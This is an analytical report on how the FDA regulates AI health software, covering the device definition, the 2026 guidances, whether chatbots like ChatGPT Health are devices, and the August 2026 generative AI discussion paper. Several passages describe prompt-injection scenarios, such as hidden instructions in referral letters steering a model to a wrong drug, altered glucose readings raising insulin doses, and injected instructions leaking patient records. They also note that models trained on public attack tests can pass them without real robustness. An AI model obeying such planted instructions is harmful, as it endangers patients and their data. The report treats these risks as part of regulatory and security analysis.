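A product that doesn't qualify for an exclusion is still a device only if it has a medical purpose under section 201(h). An ordinary calculator, for example, isn't addressed to health professionals, but it isn't a device because it has no medical purpose. A company that denies intending to give any medical recommendations can therefore dispute the FDA's statement about patients.

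Even software for doctors can fail the exclusion's other conditions. The FDA treats any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, which would include a phone photo of a rash. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it remains a device. General-purpose models accept images and long tables of readings as well as text, so it is hard for a developer to promise that its product will stay within the exclusion.

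Independent review may be even harder for a language model. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the data behind the software and how they validated it, and that the output flag any missing or unexpected patient information. It also does not apply the exclusion to urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the output and is more likely to defer to the software. A chatbot can produce a fluent justification for almost any recommendation, but the justification may not reflect how it reached the answer. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, considers it unsettled whether tools built on language models can meet the independent-review condition in its January comparison, *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026).

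Congress was relying on the doctor to catch mistakes, but doctors may be less able to catch an attack. If a hidden instruction in a referral letter steers a model towards the wrong drug, the model may still cite a real guideline, and a doctor who checks the citation would find nothing wrong.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring an excluded function back under device law by issuing a final order, after notice and a comment period, finding that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Without such an order, the FDA has no power over an excluded function unless Congress changes the law.

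### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its guidances on decision support and on general wellness products. It reissued the decision support guidance on January 29. Both guidances are nonbinding and describe how the agency interprets the law and where it plans to enforce it. They fit the administration's emphasis on deregulation and innovation, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

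The main change for decision support is that the FDA now does not intend to enforce device law against software that gives a doctor a single option, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exclusion. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics complained that developers had to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment.

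For example, a tool may recommend one antibiotic to a doctor based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics without being regulated as a device. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will treat it as a device and regulate it. Software may also estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble without being regulated, but not the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. The guidance gives many such examples but no general test of when only one option is appropriate.

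FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the FDA's new position "a bit confusing", because the guidance still treats "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" as failing the conditions for the exclusion. Software that gives a single answer therefore still counts as a device, but the FDA has said that it will mostly not enforce the device requirements against it.

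The FDA has no authority over an excluded function, because it is not legally a device. A function under enforcement discretion may legally be a device, but the FDA has chosen not to apply the device requirements to it. In both cases the maker files nothing and the FDA does not review the product's security. But the FDA can end enforcement discretion by revising its guidance, which is much easier than persuading Congress to amend the statute to end an exclusion.

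A small difference in intended use can change how software is regulated. According to a table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the statute excludes software for a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease from the definition of a device. Software that relates a healthy lifestyle to the risk or impact of a chronic disease gets only enforcement discretion. So an app that encourages daily walks is not a device, but one that encourages them as a way of living well with type 2 diabetes may be a device for which the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements.

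FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) also loosens the policy on sensors. A wristband that estimates blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin can now count as a wellness product if it is low risk, its maker intends the readings solely for wellness, and they don't guide medical care. Its advertising, interface and functions must avoid diagnostic thresholds, treatment guidance and most references to specific diseases. It may suggest that a user see a professional about an unusual reading, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

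These limits suit a wristband better than a conversational assistant. Someone with crushing chest pain needs an assistant to mention a heart attack and tell them to call an ambulance. An assistant that kept to the wellness rules could say little more than that a professional's opinion might be helpful. A company that wanted its assistant to give good answers about illness could not realistically rely on this policy.

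People disagree about how much the guidances changed. *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, connects them with the wave of health products launched in January. It suggests that the wearables company WHOOP, which had received an FDA warning letter six months earlier, now has an easier path. Innolitics thinks the FDA mostly clarified existing policy, and that the new allowance for sensors deliberately excludes what WHOOP had done. Innolitics's reading is better supported, at least for patients' software, because in the January text the FDA still treats recommendations to patients as device functions and refers their makers to its existing policies.

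### Are consumer health chatbots already devices?

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argued in May 2026 that they are, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*. The centre is a health law institute at Harvard. Their target was ChatGPT Health, then still a separate area of ChatGPT, and their argument has five premises:

1. A product that meets the legal definition is a device, whatever its maker calls it.
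2. The FDA may infer intended use from any relevant evidence, including design and known use.
3. People will use ChatGPT Health to find out what is wrong with them, and OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbot about their health.
4. OpenAI has not built in restrictions that would prevent this, and leaving them out is a design choice.
5. A single device function is enough to bring the product under the FDA's authority.

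They conclude that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device, and that the FDA should be obliged to act.

The opening premise is hard to dispute. OpenAI's January disclaimer that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is evidence about its purpose but does not decide the matter. The FDA's position that generative AI can fall anywhere on the spectrum rules out calling every health chatbot a device, but it is compatible with the premise because Martin and Peile argue from what this product is for.

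Lower courts, at least, have also firmly established that many kinds of evidence can show a product's intended use. This is the main answer to the view that chatbots escape device regulation because their makers claim so little for them. Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, written in December 2025 about mental health apps, defends that view. It argues that these apps offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises and "do not claim and are not intended to treat any specific medical condition". It contrasts them with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps that the FDA regulates and whose makers market them as treatments.

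This contrast shows how much claims matter. But the same article reports that a chatbot called Therabot reduced depressive symptoms by 51 percent. Under the FDA's explanation of its 2021 rule, a product's known effects can be evidence of its purpose, so a developer that publicises such results may undermine its own disclaimer. The article also relies on the premise that mental health apps don't tailor medical interventions to the individual. That premise fits a breathing exercise but poorly describes a product that reads a user's lab results and medication list before answering.

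In January 2026, Reason argued that companies have leeway as long as their tools are "providing information" rather than diagnosing disease. This probably describes the FDA's current enforcement fairly well, but it is weaker as a reading of the law, because section 520(o) has no general exclusion for information given to patients. A medical encyclopaedia stays outside device law because it describes diseases in general. Martin and Peile point out that ChatGPT Health, unlike a site such as WebMD, tailors its answers to the records a person has uploaded. An answer such as "Your potassium is low, and your blood pressure tablet may be the cause" is information, but it is also quite close to a diagnosis.

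Evidence of actual use has become stronger since the paper was written. The paper largely assumed that people would ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough. Pew's June survey has since shown that many American adults use chatbots to work out what is wrong with them. OpenAI publishes its own count of people asking health questions, so it can hardly deny knowing about this use. As explained above, the 2021 amendment does not protect it from the consequences of that knowledge.

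The argument about missing restrictions is the weakest part of the case. In the FDA's examples, such as the size of a stent, a design indicates a medical purpose because someone shaped the product to suit that purpose. Failing to prevent a medical use is different. Search engines don't stop people from looking up their symptoms, and few would call them medical devices for that reason.

The FDA's treatment of locked features gives Martin and Peile some support. The agency says in the Federal Register that it may not review a software function that the maker has designed in but locked, and that the maker must get any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. OpenAI could have locked diagnosis, in a sense, by training its model to refuse. It is unclear how far the comparison holds, because the FDA was discussing makers that already had a device under review. Innolitics nonetheless advises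 developers to build in real restrictions, since a disclaimer carries little weight if a chatbot routinely tells people how to manage a disease.

OpenAI's extensive work with physicians on its models' medical answers is better evidence of design, because it looks like shaping a product for a medical purpose. OpenAI could reply that it was making an existing use safer, and the FDA is somewhat receptive to such arguments. For example, when a drug company sends doctors extra warnings about an unapproved use, the agency does not treat the warnings as evidence that the company intends that use. It would be perverse if a company could keep its chatbot from being classed as a device by neglecting to test its medical answers.

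If ChatGPT's interpretation of symptoms is a device function, the FDA can review that function and assess how the product's other functions, such as a plugin that can send data out, affect it. That does not give the FDA authority over everything else ChatGPT does. Martin and Peile's premise about a single function is right, but they conclude a little too much from it.

Their legal conclusion is plausible for a product that connects to medical records and interprets them for patients, although no court has tested it. It is weaker for an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI made the two more alike in July, when it brought connected records into ordinary conversations. Until then, it could say that any medical purpose was confined to a separate area of the product.

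Even if Martin and Peile are right that ChatGPT Health was a device, the FDA could lawfully do nothing about it. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

### The six cases under device law

| Case | Is it a device? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary chatbot, asked about chest pain | Uncertain | Whether its maker intends it for use in diagnosis |
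| 2. Consumer product connected to records | Probably, where it interprets symptoms or suggests treatment | The maker's intention; no exclusion covers such advice to patients |
| 3. Model drafting notes in a hospital | Usually not | Whether it only records and summarises |
| 4. Model recommending a diagnosis to a doctor | It depends | The four conditions for decision support |
| 5. Start-up's treatment-advice app | The app almost certainly; the rented model probably not | Each company's own intended use |
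| 6. Agent that renews prescriptions or adjusts insulin | Yes for insulin; probably for prescriptions | It takes part in treatment, and no professional reviews each step |

Amazon's Health AI belongs to case 2 because its advice goes to patients. Its link to One Medical, a primary care chain, brings much of its data under HIPAA but doesn't affect whether it meets the definition of a device. Simpler functions of the same product, such as storing a record or booking an appointment, would still fall outside that definition.

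A model that drafts notes usually isn't a medical device either, because writing down what a doctor found is not diagnosis. The FDA lists patient summaries and help with discharge papers among the functions that can qualify for the exclusion. If the model also suggests what the findings mean, it falls under case 4.

When a hospital's doctors use a general-purpose model, whether it counts as a device can change from one question to the next. If a doctor asks it to suggest treatments for chronic back pain from a written history, the model may be excluded from the device definition if the doctor can check its reasoning. If it gives a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable, the FDA may exercise enforcement discretion. If the doctor adds a scan, or needs an answer within minutes about a patient with chest pain, the model is performing a device function, provided that the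 developer intended that use. A developer can discourage such uses in its contract and instructions, but it may not be able to see whether the doctors follow them.

The start-up in case 5 has the weakest argument that its product is not a medical device, because it advertises advice on treating disease and gives it to patients. Under the regulation on intended use, a seller that intends a product for uses other than those its supplier intended must provide the labelling for the new uses, so responsibility falls on the start-up rather than on the model's developer. The start-up therefore needs the FDA's permission for a product whose most important part, the model, it cannot inspect. The FDA addressed this problem in a discussion paper in August 2026.

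An agent that adjusts insulin is the clearest example of a device, because it acts on the body, will usually work from a stream of glucose readings, and sets doses that nobody checks first. Whether software that renews prescriptions is a device is more contested. In January 2026 a company called Doctronic began offering AI-powered renewals in Utah for $4 each, and the FDA did not step in, largely because it does not regulate the practice of medicine, according to Reason. But that principle protects the judgement of licensed people, and the FDA's 2021 rule describes health care providers as individuals with a state's authority to practise, so it is not clear that the principle covers software. Reason also places Doctronic among low-risk tools that do not recommend treatment directly, but that description is a poor fit for a service that decides whether someone keeps taking a drug.

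A general-purpose model can fall outside section 201(h)'s definition of a device because the definition covers products "intended for use in" medical purposes. Neither section 201(h) nor section 520(o) exempts general-purpose products as such. But under the regulation, intended use depends on the objective intent of whoever is responsible for the labelling, and the developer labels its model as an assistant for everything. In a hospital, software that makes recommendations "to a health care professional" can also be excluded, as long as a doctor can review the basis for each one.

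Whether health software counts as a medical device can depend on how a company describes it, regardless of how secure it is. A company that advertised its assistant as a way to diagnose chest pain would normally need FDA review first. A competitor could offer the same model, with the same vulnerability to hidden instructions, and avoid that review by making more modest claims.

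## How the FDA reviews a device before sale, and its 2026 ideas for generative AI

To get a health product through FDA review, a company may have to supply anything from a short technical file to years of clinical trials, depending on the product's risk and whether the FDA has already accepted something similar. These rules suit software that does one job, such as flagging a suspected stroke on a scan, but are a poorer fit for generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might review medical devices that use generative AI, including how it might assess their resistance to hostile instructions.

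### Three classes and three routes to market

The FDA puts each type of device in one of three classes. Class I is low risk (a tongue depressor), Class II is moderate (an infusion pump) and Class III is high (a pacemaker). Makers in every class must follow general controls, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, include registering with the FDA, reporting adverse events and meeting the agency's quality management rules. What a maker must file before sale depends largely on the device's class, and most Class I devices need no filing.

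Most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k), named after a section of the Act. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, but they may differ technically if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and tests show that the new device performs as well. A company whose app measures the heart on ultrasound scans can therefore compare it with an earlier app, often without running a clinical trial. Most authorised AI devices took this route.

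A De Novo request is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The maker must show that general controls, plus any special controls the FDA sets for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorized IDx-DR through this route. IDx-DR is software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. A successful request creates a new device type, so a competitor can file a 510(k) and name the first device as its predicate.

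Premarket approval, the route for Class III devices, is the most demanding. The maker must prove that its own device is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials, and can't rely on a comparison with another device.

The start-up in case 5, which sells treatment advice built on a rented model, would probably need a De Novo request, because it would struggle to find a predicate that discusses treatment with patients in open conversation. The insulin agent in case 6 could be compared with older dosing software, but that software accepts only numbers, so it isn't exposed to prompt injection and provides no standard for resisting it.

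The FDA's current agreement with device makers, whose fees help fund reviews, sets targets for most decisions: 90 days for a 510(k), 150 for a De Novo request, and 180 for a premarket approval, or 320 if the agency consults an outside panel. These targets exclude the time a company spends answering the FDA's questions, so the total wait is often much longer. OpenAI began rolling out its redesigned health product 197 days after launching the original. If a De Novo review had started on launch day and taken 150 days without a pause, its findings would have been current for less than seven weeks.

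The FDA can also exempt a type of Class II device from 510(k) review. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA has considered this for several kinds of AI radiology software. An exempt device must still meet the general controls, but the FDA doesn't review it before sale.

### Changing the software later

The FDA authorises a device as it stands at the time of review. If the manufacturer later changes it in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the device normally needs a new 510(k) or, if it is Class III, a supplement to its approval. This is manageable for a pacemaker but harder for software, which companies update constantly.

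A predetermined change control plan removes some of that work. In its original submission, the maker describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must reach. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

Suppose a company sells software that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. Its plan might let it retrain the software every year on new photographs, as long as the new version misses no more melanomas than the old one on a test set kept aside for this purpose. If a version passes, the company records the result and releases it without filing again. The usual rules apply to changes the plan doesn't cover, such as making the software diagnose eczema.

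The FDA proposed the idea in 2019. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote the idea into the Act in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

These plans work best for changes that the maker controls and can foresee, and many updates to a rented model don't meet those conditions. A start-up could promise to rerun a set of tests after every update it learns about, but a fixed set of tests would cover only the attacks known when the FDA reviewed the plan.

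### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

According to the government, the FDA has not authorised any generative AI device. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found none among the roughly 1,450 authorised devices that use AI. A spokesperson for HHS, the FDA's parent department, has since told MedTech Dive that the total has passed 1,500 and still includes no generative AI devices.

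The consultancy Innolitics appears to disagree. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites a product from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared through a 510(k), number K253281, on December 23, 2025. Innolitics describes it as a narrow function that uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision.

Both accounts can be right if they count different things. DataGuidance reports that in 2024 an FDA advisory committee worked with a definition covering devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, meaning a fixed set of rules.

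A product of this kind might help patients adjust a dose. It would use a language model to collect the morning's glucose reading, however the patient phrases it, and then look up the dose in a table that the doctor has approved. The FDA could reasonably regard the table as performing the medical function and the model as an interface to it. This is the most likely reason the government still counted no generative AI devices after the FDA cleared UpDoc's product.

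This design also limits what an attacker can do. A hidden instruction might make the model record a reading of 240 instead of 140, and the patient would get too high a dose, but the dose would still come from the doctor's table. A general-purpose assistant has no such table, so UpDoc's clearance is a weak precedent for the health products that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon sell.

Other companies' generative tools are earlier in the process, with a breakthrough designation that doesn't permit a sale. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given this designation to tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, which interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and to one from Modella AI that analyses pathology images along with clinical data.

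A pilot programme called TEMPO lets some companies offer devices to patients without premarket authorisation while they collect data on real-world use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. So a few patients may already be being treated with generative AI with the FDA's knowledge, before any such product has passed premarket review.

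Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work, and that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig."

### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, dated August 18, 2026, is a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Many in the industry had expected draft guidance, according to Covington. The paper grew out of a November 2024 meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee.

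The FDA starts from the view that its usual method of testing software may not work for generative AI. Software that looks for bleeding on a head scan takes a scan and answers yes or no, so a well-chosen set of scans can represent most of what it will meet. But a patient can ask a chatbot anything, in any words, over any number of turns. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's view that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

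The same problem arises with doctors, since no exam can cover every patient they will see. The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach, adapted from how clinicians are trained and licensed. A device would undergo standard tests, then a demonstration that it works in realistic conditions, and then further checks while in use. Some academics would go further and license AI systems much as states license doctors, but the FDA proposes to stay within device review.

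The comparison with doctors is less helpful for security. Medical boards don't test whether a candidate will obey an instruction hidden in a referral letter, because no doctor would. An instruction that works on one copy of a model can also work on every other copy, while a lie that fools one doctor may not fool the next.

### The risk grid

How much evidence a device needs would depend on its place on a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently the software acts, in four steps:

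1. It gives information without pointing to any action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It gives information that directs an action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output, from limited to severe.

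Innolitics reports several of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, is high risk even though the software only supplies information. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is rated lower risk than software that independently starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. That drug can cause fatal bleeding, so a mistake could do much more harm.

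The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. Because a conversation can begin with general information and gradually turn into advice, the agency would look at realistic conversations as well as single answers. It would count both too little and too much caution as errors, since an assistant that sends everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

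According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients are less able to judge whether an answer is reliable. The agency asks a similar question about general doctors and specialists.

On this grid, the chest pain question in case 1 would rank high, close to the start-up's treatment advice in case 5, even though an ordinary chatbot is the product whose status as a device is most uncertain. The insulin agent in case 6 would rank near the top on both axes. The note-drafting model in case 3 would normally be left off the grid because it usually isn't a device.

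The grid measures the consequences of an incorrect output, so it leaves out some of the harm an attacker can do, such as stealing medical records. An assistant that gives advice only about rashes, but can also read ten years of a patient's records and send email, would rank low on the grid because a mistake about a rash is rarely serious. It would still need a good deal of security scrutiny. If the FDA scaled its security expectations by this grid alone, it would probably ask too little of products like this.

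### Ten benchmarks

Before sale, a device would first go through benchmarking, which means running large numbers of test questions through it without involving patients. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them according to the device's intended use and risk. Innolitics summarises what each would examine:

| Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Whether it escalates in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
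| Staying within scope | Resistance to adversarial prompts, prompt injection and emotional manipulation; refusing too much also fails |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
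| Working with numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, and whether users come to trust it too readily |
| Reliability | Consistent answers when testers repeat or rephrase a question |
| Performance across groups | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Acting as an agent | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps |

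The second element is the closest to security testing. If the FDA adopted it, a maker would have to show the agency how its product held up against prompt injection before selling it, which would be security vetting, at least in part.

But the element concerns whether a device stays within its scope, and some attacks don't take it outside that scope. If an attacker gets an insulin app to recommend 30 units instead of 20, the app is still recommending doses, as its maker intended. Tests of its arithmetic might not reveal the weakness either, if they didn't include an attacker. An attack that copies a patient's records to a stranger may not change the advice at all. The agent element could catch some of these failures, because it would test whether the device asks a human before taking an irreversible step such as sending data out.

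*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes benchmarks as reusable tests that measure performance at a specific point in time. Reuse lets reviewers compare products fairly, but it also lets developers train their models to pass. The FDA acknowledges that a model's training data may include a public benchmark's questions, which inflates the model's score. This weakness matters more when testing resistance to attacks than when testing medical knowledge. Training on questions about kidney doses may still teach a model something about kidney doses, but training it to refuse a hundred known attacks may not help it refuse the next one, because attackers will look for something new.

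The FDA expects whoever judges the answers to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer, even if the judge is a language model. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is also considering whether qualified third parties could maintain the test data and do parts of the assessment. An outside laboratory that kept its attacks secret and updated them regularly would avoid much of the problem with reused tests.

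### Clinical confirmation

Good benchmark scores don't guarantee that a device will work in a clinic, so the FDA would also want clinical confirmation. Innolitics sets out five methods, in order of increasing rigour. The simplest is to run the device on information from past patients, with some synthetic cases where real ones are scarce. The second is a shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside real care but staff never see its output. In the third, actors play patients, as they do in medical school exams. In the fourth, clinicians judge the device's responses to real cases. The most rigorous is a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomised trial.

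Not every device would need a prospective study. Lenz considers the methods reasonable and notes that all have precedents in device review. She thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that makers already do, and that the new names may confuse as much as they clarify. Makers normally test a device against requirements they set when designing it, and she thinks the paper skips the earlier question of how to write such requirements for a product whose answers vary.

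All five methods use ordinary patients, or actors playing them, so they are better at revealing bad advice than at revealing weak defences against attacks. A shadow deployment might process thousands of referral letters without receiving a malicious one, and the first malicious letter to arrive later could still harm a patient.

The standard of success is also harder to set for security. For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". Clinicians' performance provides no similar benchmark for how often a prompt injection can be allowed to succeed. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts is still a risk, because an attacker can automate a thousand attempts in an afternoon.

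### More monitoring in exchange for less certainty

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if the maker monitors it more closely after sale. The maker might rerun the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance. The agency also asks whether supervisory AI agents could do some of this monitoring.

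Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review and so has a commercial interest, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. It also argues that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted and continues as the model changes. This argument is good for ordinary errors, because reviewers who sample enough conversations will notice if an assistant misreads one lab result in 500.

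Attacks are less likely to show up in a sample. If clinicians review 1% of conversations and an attacker corrupts 20 conversations, there is about an 82% chance that the sample contains none of the 20. Automated monitoring of every conversation would do better, but only if it could recognise the attack, and the records might already have leaked by then. Before sale, the FDA could sensibly accept more uncertainty about the quality of a low-risk device's advice without accepting more about its security.

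The exchange may not happen. According to Lenz, the FDA has already said in guidance that data collected after sale can settle remaining questions about a device, but in her experience it has been reluctant to rely on such data.

### The finished product and the model inside it

The FDA would evaluate the product that reaches the user and "not the foundation model standing alone". The legal reason is that the agency regulates medical devices, and a general-purpose model usually isn't one. Evaluating the whole product also makes practical sense, because the start-up in case 5 adds its own instructions, medical sources and safety filters to the rented model, and these can change its behaviour a great deal. A test of the bare model could therefore miss both the flaws the start-up introduced and the fixes it made.

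Device review is also the right place to test some attacks. Whether a prompt injection can leak a patient's records depends on whether the product can read records and send messages, which the start-up decides. But the tendency to follow hidden instructions lies largely in the model. If 50 start-ups build on the same model, each would have to test for that weakness separately, and none could fix it at the source. The FDA also has no occasion to examine a model if nobody builds a device on it, or if the only product is a chatbot that the agency doesn't treat as a device.

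The FDA's idea for addressing part of this problem is a foundation model master file. It would extend the existing programme for device master files, which lets a supplier give the agency confidential information about a component. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared it in MedTech Dive to drug review, where the manufacturer of a gel capsule may not want to tell a drug company how it makes the capsule, but the FDA needs to know.

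In rough outline, the model's developer would submit a file to the FDA, which would keep it confidential. The developer would then give the start-up permission to cite the file in its own premarket submission, and the FDA's reviewer would read it while assessing the app. The start-up would never have to see the file's contents.

Innolitics lists what the FDA would like the file to cover: the model's architecture, where its training data came from, how it fails on health questions, how it performs for different groups, its guardrails, whether audit logs are available, and what the developer promises about announcing updates. The list doesn't include the results of attempts to break those guardrails, which would be the most useful information for a security reviewer.

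Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the start-up would still have to prove that its own device is safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes. Filing would also be voluntary. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the scheme useful. Innolitics suggests that a developer could use a file to attract device makers as customers, which may appeal to a smaller company that specialises in health. A developer with hundreds of millions of users might see little gain, and its lawyers might worry that a file about the model's performance on health questions would look like evidence of a medical intended use. Making filing compulsory would avoid the incentive problem but would need a clear legal basis.

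The other difficulty is that a developer can update a model on its own servers overnight, changing how a device built on it behaves even though the device's maker has done nothing. The FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to such changes. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A start-up could insist on advance notice or on staying with one fixed version of the model. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes.

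Staying on one version of the model keeps the device as the FDA reviewed it, but also keeps any security flaws. If the developer repairs a flaw in a newer version, the start-up has to choose between a model with a known flaw and one it hasn't tested for medical use. The FDA is considering a range of approaches to changes, from a note in the device maker's own records to authorisation before the change takes effect. Waiting for authorisation of an urgent security fix could leave patients exposed for months.

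### What the FDA left open

The FDA did not say which products are devices, so a developer cannot tell from the paper whether its chatbot needs review. Covington quotes the FDA's remark that "some or all" of the ways people now use generative AI in health care may fall outside the focus of the agency's oversight. The FDA also did not explain how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

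The agency also declined to say whether it already has the legal authority to do what it describes. Lenz thinks the ideas for review before sale fit within existing processes, but those for monitoring after sale may need new powers. If the FDA authorised a device with less certainty in exchange for a promise of more monitoring, but lacked the power to enforce that promise, patients would carry the extra risk and get little in return.

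In 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the FDA specify which legal changes would help it oversee AI devices. In its funding law for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress told the FDA to report within 90 days on any new powers it needs to oversee these devices after release, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The comments, and what the FDA has done since

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

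The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, hospitals and developers of foundation models, broadly supports the grid but wants to limit its role. It argues that the FDA should first decide whether a function is a device at all, and then use the grid to decide how much evidence to ask for, not as a new classification system. The Chamber also worries that if a small difference in wording moved a product into a much more demanding category, companies would design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The concern is reasonable because device law already has this problem with intended use.

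The Chamber opposes treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. It says the risk depends on whether anything stands between the output and a medical decision. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is less dangerous than one that recommends changing a drug today. The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", because it suggests a general ability that a device may not have, and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device is supposed to perform. Such tests would be easier to interpret, but they would probably reveal less about what a general-purpose model does when an attacker draws it away from its task.

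Health care providers were more concerned with who is responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. For security at least, their case is strong, since a doctor can notice an odd dose but can't test a model for hidden vulnerabilities. The AMA, the largest American association of doctors, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and still supports innovation.

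Device makers have been wary of new rules. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, their main lobby group, argued after the 2024 committee meeting that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI. The American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. Device companies made a similar argument to AdvaMed's in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, while patients called for stronger reporting after sale, according to MedTech Dive. Individual companies' views differ. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the discussion paper and said that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face a patchwork of rules or a reaction to somebody else's bad behaviour. Aidoc's chief executive called specific guidance helpful but not critical.

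Some patient advocates want the FDA to look beyond devices. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's interest in monitoring and described commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Their concern conflicts with the Chamber's first request. If the FDA takes a narrow view of what counts as a device, as many companies would like, the chatbots that worry Owens and Gil Abinader will stay outside any review it designs.

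The FDA has since taken only small steps. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in early October the agency named AI among its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, though that guidance may not cover generative AI. HHS says the discussion paper will inform future guidance but gives no date. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, judging by what happened last time. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the final guidance on change control plans that grew out of it is dated August 2025. In the meantime, the agency may make policy one product at a time, as it did with the first change control plans, and the first company to bring it a truly generative device will help decide what the others must show.

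## The cybersecurity review built into device clearance

The FDA has not settled how it will review generative AI, but it already reviews the security of connected devices before they go on sale. Since March 2023, a company seeking to sell an internet-connected insulin pump has had to tell the agency how it will keep attackers out. An AI health assistant submitted to the FDA as a medical device would face the same requirement. The requirement is the closest thing in US health law to mandatory security vetting, although Congress and the FDA seem to have had pumps and monitors in mind rather than chatbots.

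### What Congress requires

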